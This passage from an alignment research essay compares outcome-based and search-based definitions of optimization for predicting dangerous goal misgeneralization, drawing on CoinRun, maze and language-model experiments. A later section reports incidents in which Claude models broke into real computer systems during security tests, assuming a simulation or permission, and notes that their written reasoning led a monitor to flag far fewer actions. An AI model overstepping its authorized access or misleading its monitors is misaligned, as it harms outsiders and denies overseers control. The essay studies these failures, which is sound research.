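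However, this is weak evidence about wrong goals. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion, and *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's technical "incoherence" isn't what people normally mean by the word. For example, suppose a model sabotages its task in one run out of ten, always for the same purpose, and works properly in the rest. If sabotage counts as 1 and proper work as 0, the average squared error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance. So 90% of the error counts as "incoherent", even though every act of sabotage serves the same goal.

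### Whether search makes danger easier to find

A commenter on *Consequentialist Models as a Superset of Mesaoptimizers* expects that a network with explicit search will usually have an identifiable part that scores possible results, and that researchers could read the network's objective from that part. If the network instead relies on many heuristics, they might have to study large parts of it along with its surroundings. Hubinger similarly hoped that if the most worrying models do search, researchers could divide them into separate pieces.

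This is true of the planner on the board, but the Sokoban network searches without a separately stored objective. Someone who found the hybrid's planner and read its target would learn only which square the hybrid was heading for at that moment. To predict where it would go after a repainting, they would also have to read the rule that chooses the square. Hubinger is probably right that this is easy when the rule is a short, fixed list, but a trained network's rules may be long and mixed in with everything else it does.

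Understanding a mechanism doesn't always make its behaviour predictable, either. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives the example of the 3*n* + 1 procedure, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. The rule is easy to understand, but it takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26 and 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. A search with a simple objective could be similarly easy to describe and hard to predict, so the essay suggests that a network with no readable search might sometimes be safer.

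Shah and colleagues suggest looking for a model's knowledge that people don't want what it is doing, rather than looking for search. They expect the worst failures to come from models that actively mislead people, and such a model has to represent that knowledge somewhere. Researchers could try to detect it and train against it, though the resulting model might also fool their detection tools. The method could work whether or not the model searches, but it would not catch the lander, because nothing in the lander's three rules represents what its designers wanted.

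## What experiments and incidents show about predicting dangerous generalization

A definition of optimization is useful to a safety team if it helps them predict what a system will do when its surroundings change. Each definition implies a prediction that could turn out wrong.

Someone relying on outcome measures would forecast that a system that scores high in training will stay competent when conditions change and keep bringing about the same kind of outcome. This forecast fails if the system loses its competence, or if it competently brings about a different kind of outcome. Someone relying on the search definition would forecast that systems that search generalize dangerously more often than equally capable systems that don't search, or cause more harm when they do so. This forecast fails if the two groups are alike in both respects.

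*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives a reason to expect more harm. It considers a system that plans by using one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions usually help a system generalize, but if the scoring model is biased, they also make the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. On the board, for instance, a planner that heads for red reaches the wrong corner more reliably if its map is accurate.

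Ngo and colleagues extend this worry to single networks that have no separate scoring model. They say a network plans toward a goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to bring about the outcomes it favours. This definition is looser than the search definition because the objective doesn't have to be explicit. They call the extent to which existing networks do this an important open question.

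### The agent that ran past the coin

In the best-known experiment on this kind of failure, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

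The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide this failure, because the coin is often on its path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

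The agents reached the coin in many varied levels during training, so an outcome measure taken then would have given good reason to expect their competence to last, which it did. But reaching the coin, reaching the wall and going as far right as possible all happened together in training, so no score could have shown which of them to expect afterwards.

Measures of goal-directedness have the same limit. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to four kinds of path, which they generated themselves on a 20-by-20 grid:

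| What the path shows | Probability that it comes from an agent |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 0.07 |

The score separates competent from incompetent behaviour, but it is equally high for the right goal and the wrong one. An observer can work out which goal best fits a path only from runs in which the goal has moved.

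The search definition would not have supported a clear forecast. The agents were feedforward networks, which pass information from input to output once per move, and the researchers didn't check whether the agents searched. If the agents didn't, a team that worried only about searchers would have approved them. Langosco and colleagues' experiment doesn't address mesa-optimization, but they note that this kind of failure can happen without it.

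Looking for a stored objective could even have led to the wrong forecast. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic is the closest thing in the network to an explicit objective. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so someone using it to forecast the agent's behavior would have expected the agent to stop there. Instead, the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

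Other kinds of inspection could have helped. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested CoinRun agents that could ask a mentor for help. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did not ask until they had already made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. An agent that doesn't represent the coin can't be heading for it, so this finding would have been a useful warning before anyone moved the coin, whether or not the agent searched.

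A little variety in training can also reveal or prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But when agents were trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, they kept heading for the corner until the cheese was placed across quite a large region during training. Testers therefore can't assume that a little variety is enough.

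Langosco and colleagues also built the game of keys and chests that Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

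### Predicting from training history

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in other mazes. A general rule about which cues networks prefer is therefore unlikely to be reliable.

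Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some trained on one goal, and others trained on a second goal after the first. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first over 100 runs. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were largely predictable. The researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

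This is good evidence for outcome measures, but the tests have to include choices that distinguish between the possible goals. The researchers didn't need to know whether the agents searched, but they had to run each agent outside its training conditions, which a safety team might want to avoid.

Their other method predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It represents the agent by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. After the researchers fitted the method to the behaviour of other agents, it also worked for types of training it had not been fitted to. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second one, and when two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

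Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show one way that history can matter. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, and training as a process that changes how often the model uses each one. If policy *i* has share *w*ᵢ, and the shares are proportional to e^η for some adjustable number η, then training changes ηᵢ at the rate

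*w*ᵢ × (average reward of policy *i* − average reward of the mixture)

Suppose a controller on the board begins by following red 30% of the time, heading for the flag 20% of the time and doing something useless the other 50%. In training, red-following and flag-following always earn full reward, and the useless policy earns none. By the time the useless policy's share has fallen to 1%, red-following has 82% and flag-following 17%. Although both earn the same reward, red-following grows faster because it starts with a larger share.

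Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They first taught it to respond as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always responded as Alice.

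In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 didn't improve the model's answers for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't improve them for 2027. A developer who kept retraining the model on last year's failures would therefore not improve its answers for the current year.

The researchers built the failures into these models, so the models show that a model can improve in training and still fail completely elsewhere, but not how often that happens. The model could still answer the questions labelled B, so it failed without losing the ability. The construction doesn't require search either, since a fixed list of cases like Barnett's would behave the same way.

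Language model agents that nobody has deliberately built to fail are harder to classify. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift by asking agents in an investing simulation what their goal was after their instructions had changed. When switching goals was the only pressure on them, the agents whose stated goal had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two goals, such as high profits and low emissions. A test that sorts every system into "right goal" or "wrong goal" would miss these mixtures.

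*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closest to using both behavioural evidence and internal probes on one system. The researchers gave the model grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. But the study didn't test whether behaviour or the probes could better predict that the model would pick up useless keys.

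### Consistent and scattered errors

The CoinRun agents kept failing in the same way, but Hägele and colleagues found that language models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally at least 30 times each. They call the share of the error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

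Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain why longer reasoning went with more scattered errors. To check this, the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were still more scattered, although about equally accurate. Telling the models to reason for longer didn't have this effect, and it made most models' errors slightly less scattered. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

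In one experiment, researchers trained networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This suggests a network can have the right target and still be an unsteady optimizer. However, imitating each step of an optimizer doesn't require comparing options, so the experiment doesn't show how networks that search would fail.

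Error-incoherence is related to how narrow a system's outcomes are, but a system with widely spread outcomes can still have low error-incoherence. When the red paint is in the wrong corner, the red-following rule always misses the flag, so its incoherence is 0. A controller that leaves the token on a random square has 4 bits of entropy and misses the flag 15 times in 16. If the tester records only success or failure and uses squared error, only 6% of this controller's error is variance, so it looks almost as consistent as the rule. If the tester records the square where the token ended up, the share rises to 50%.

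These experiments show little about dangerous generalization because they didn't separate a training cue from the intended goal. This limitation is separate from the critics' objection that scattered errors can serve a consistent goal. Hägele and colleagues also believed that the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted. Where the two don't match, they worry that consistent error would make up most of the total error as models improve.

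### Diagnosing the security-test incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They kept working competently on the assigned exercise for many hours, and their work harmed outsiders.

This resembles dangerous generalization. Many of the models' training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests this may bias the models toward concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the assumption "this is only a simulation" was reliable in training and then failed, like the red paint. But Anthropic found no definitive cause.

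Anthropic's first diagnosis, in July, relied on the models' written reasoning. The models regularly described the internet as simulated, so Anthropic concluded that they believed this and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

Behavioural experiments provided the strongest evidence against the first diagnosis. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged signs of a real system in its reasoning at only about 1% of its actions. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The researchers also reran the model from just before a harmful decision, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which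 it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the clearer evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the real internet reliably stopped it from going ahead.

Similar tests gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. Extra evidence that the target was real only reduced how often it continued from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. The two incidents had similar outcomes, but a developer would need to make different changes to prevent each one.

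Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. It also used tools that translate a model's activations into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, these tools gave some indication that it represented them as real. Anthropic considers this only weakly suggestive, because the tools can produce false descriptions. None of the tests were for internal search or a stored objective.

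Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The incidents are a reason to be cautious about that ranking. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

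All of this evidence came after the fact. Tests before release did not reveal this behavior because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may not apply to real systems, because the models acted this way only when they thought something about the situation was fake, which was true in the test.

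### A direct comparison

No published study seems to have compared how well the two definitions predict dangerous generalization. Such a study would need systems that perform alike in training but differ in whether they search. It would also have to separate the effect of search from the effect of each system's target. When someone moves the paint on the board, the planner reaches the flag and the red-following rule doesn't, but this is because they have different targets. Isolating the effect of search would require four controllers, with a rule and a planner for each of the two targets.

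Suppose the flag is in the top left corner and the paint moves to the bottom right. In a second test, we also add a wall just below the flag and another just above the red square. The planners keep their maps up to date. From the 16 starting squares, the token ends up as follows:

| Controller | Paint moved | Paint moved and two walls added |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that heads for the flag | Flag 16 | Flag 12, red 1, neither 3 |
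| Planner that heads for the flag | Flag 16 | Flag 16 |
| Rule that heads for red | Red 16 | Red 12, flag 1, neither 3 |
| Planner that heads for red | Red 16 | Red 16 |

In this example, the target determines which corner a controller goes to, and search determines how reliably it gets there when something is in the way. Search therefore makes the bad outcome more likely when the target is wrong and the good outcome more likely when it is right.

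Researchers can't directly choose the target of a trained network. They would have to train many networks, use interventions to find out which ones search, and match the searching and non-searching groups on success, speed and recovery from small disturbances. The searching group could consist of networks like the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues, and the other group of networks trained to copy their moves with too little computation to search. Matching the groups may be difficult, because a network that can't search will probably play Sokoban worse. The groups would match more closely on an easier game, but search might then matter less.

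The researchers would then change the cue, the goal and the obstacles separately. Moving only the paint can't distinguish a network that heads for the flag from one that heads for the flag's usual square, so the researchers have to move the flag in another test. They should also score each network on the wrong goal, to tell whether it pursued that goal or just failed at the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in a task with keys and chests by counting the keys an agent carries. No more than three chests were within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

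If networks that search and networks that don't head for the wrong target equally often, but those that search get around more obstacles, search predicts how much harm a failure does but not how often failures happen. If the networks that search also learn the wrong target more often, search predicts both. If the groups don't differ at all, checking for search adds nothing to the outcome measures. Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 50% by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 90 networks in each group, which is feasible for small networks like those of Brown and Young.

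Systems that search internally might also be safer. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and evaluate them before acting. It argues that a good evaluator can reject bad targets and so reduce this kind of failure.

The study could also compare forecasts directly. Before each change, one team would see only a network's behaviour in training, and another would see only what inspection had revealed about its mechanism. Each team would give probabilities for where the network will go. Its score would be log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. If the flag and red always coincided in training, the first team can do no better than give each a probability of 1/2, for a score of 1 bit per network. If the second team always gives 90% to the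 target it thinks it has found, it scores 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.3 when it is wrong. It would have to identify the target correctly in more than about 73% of networks to do better than the first team.
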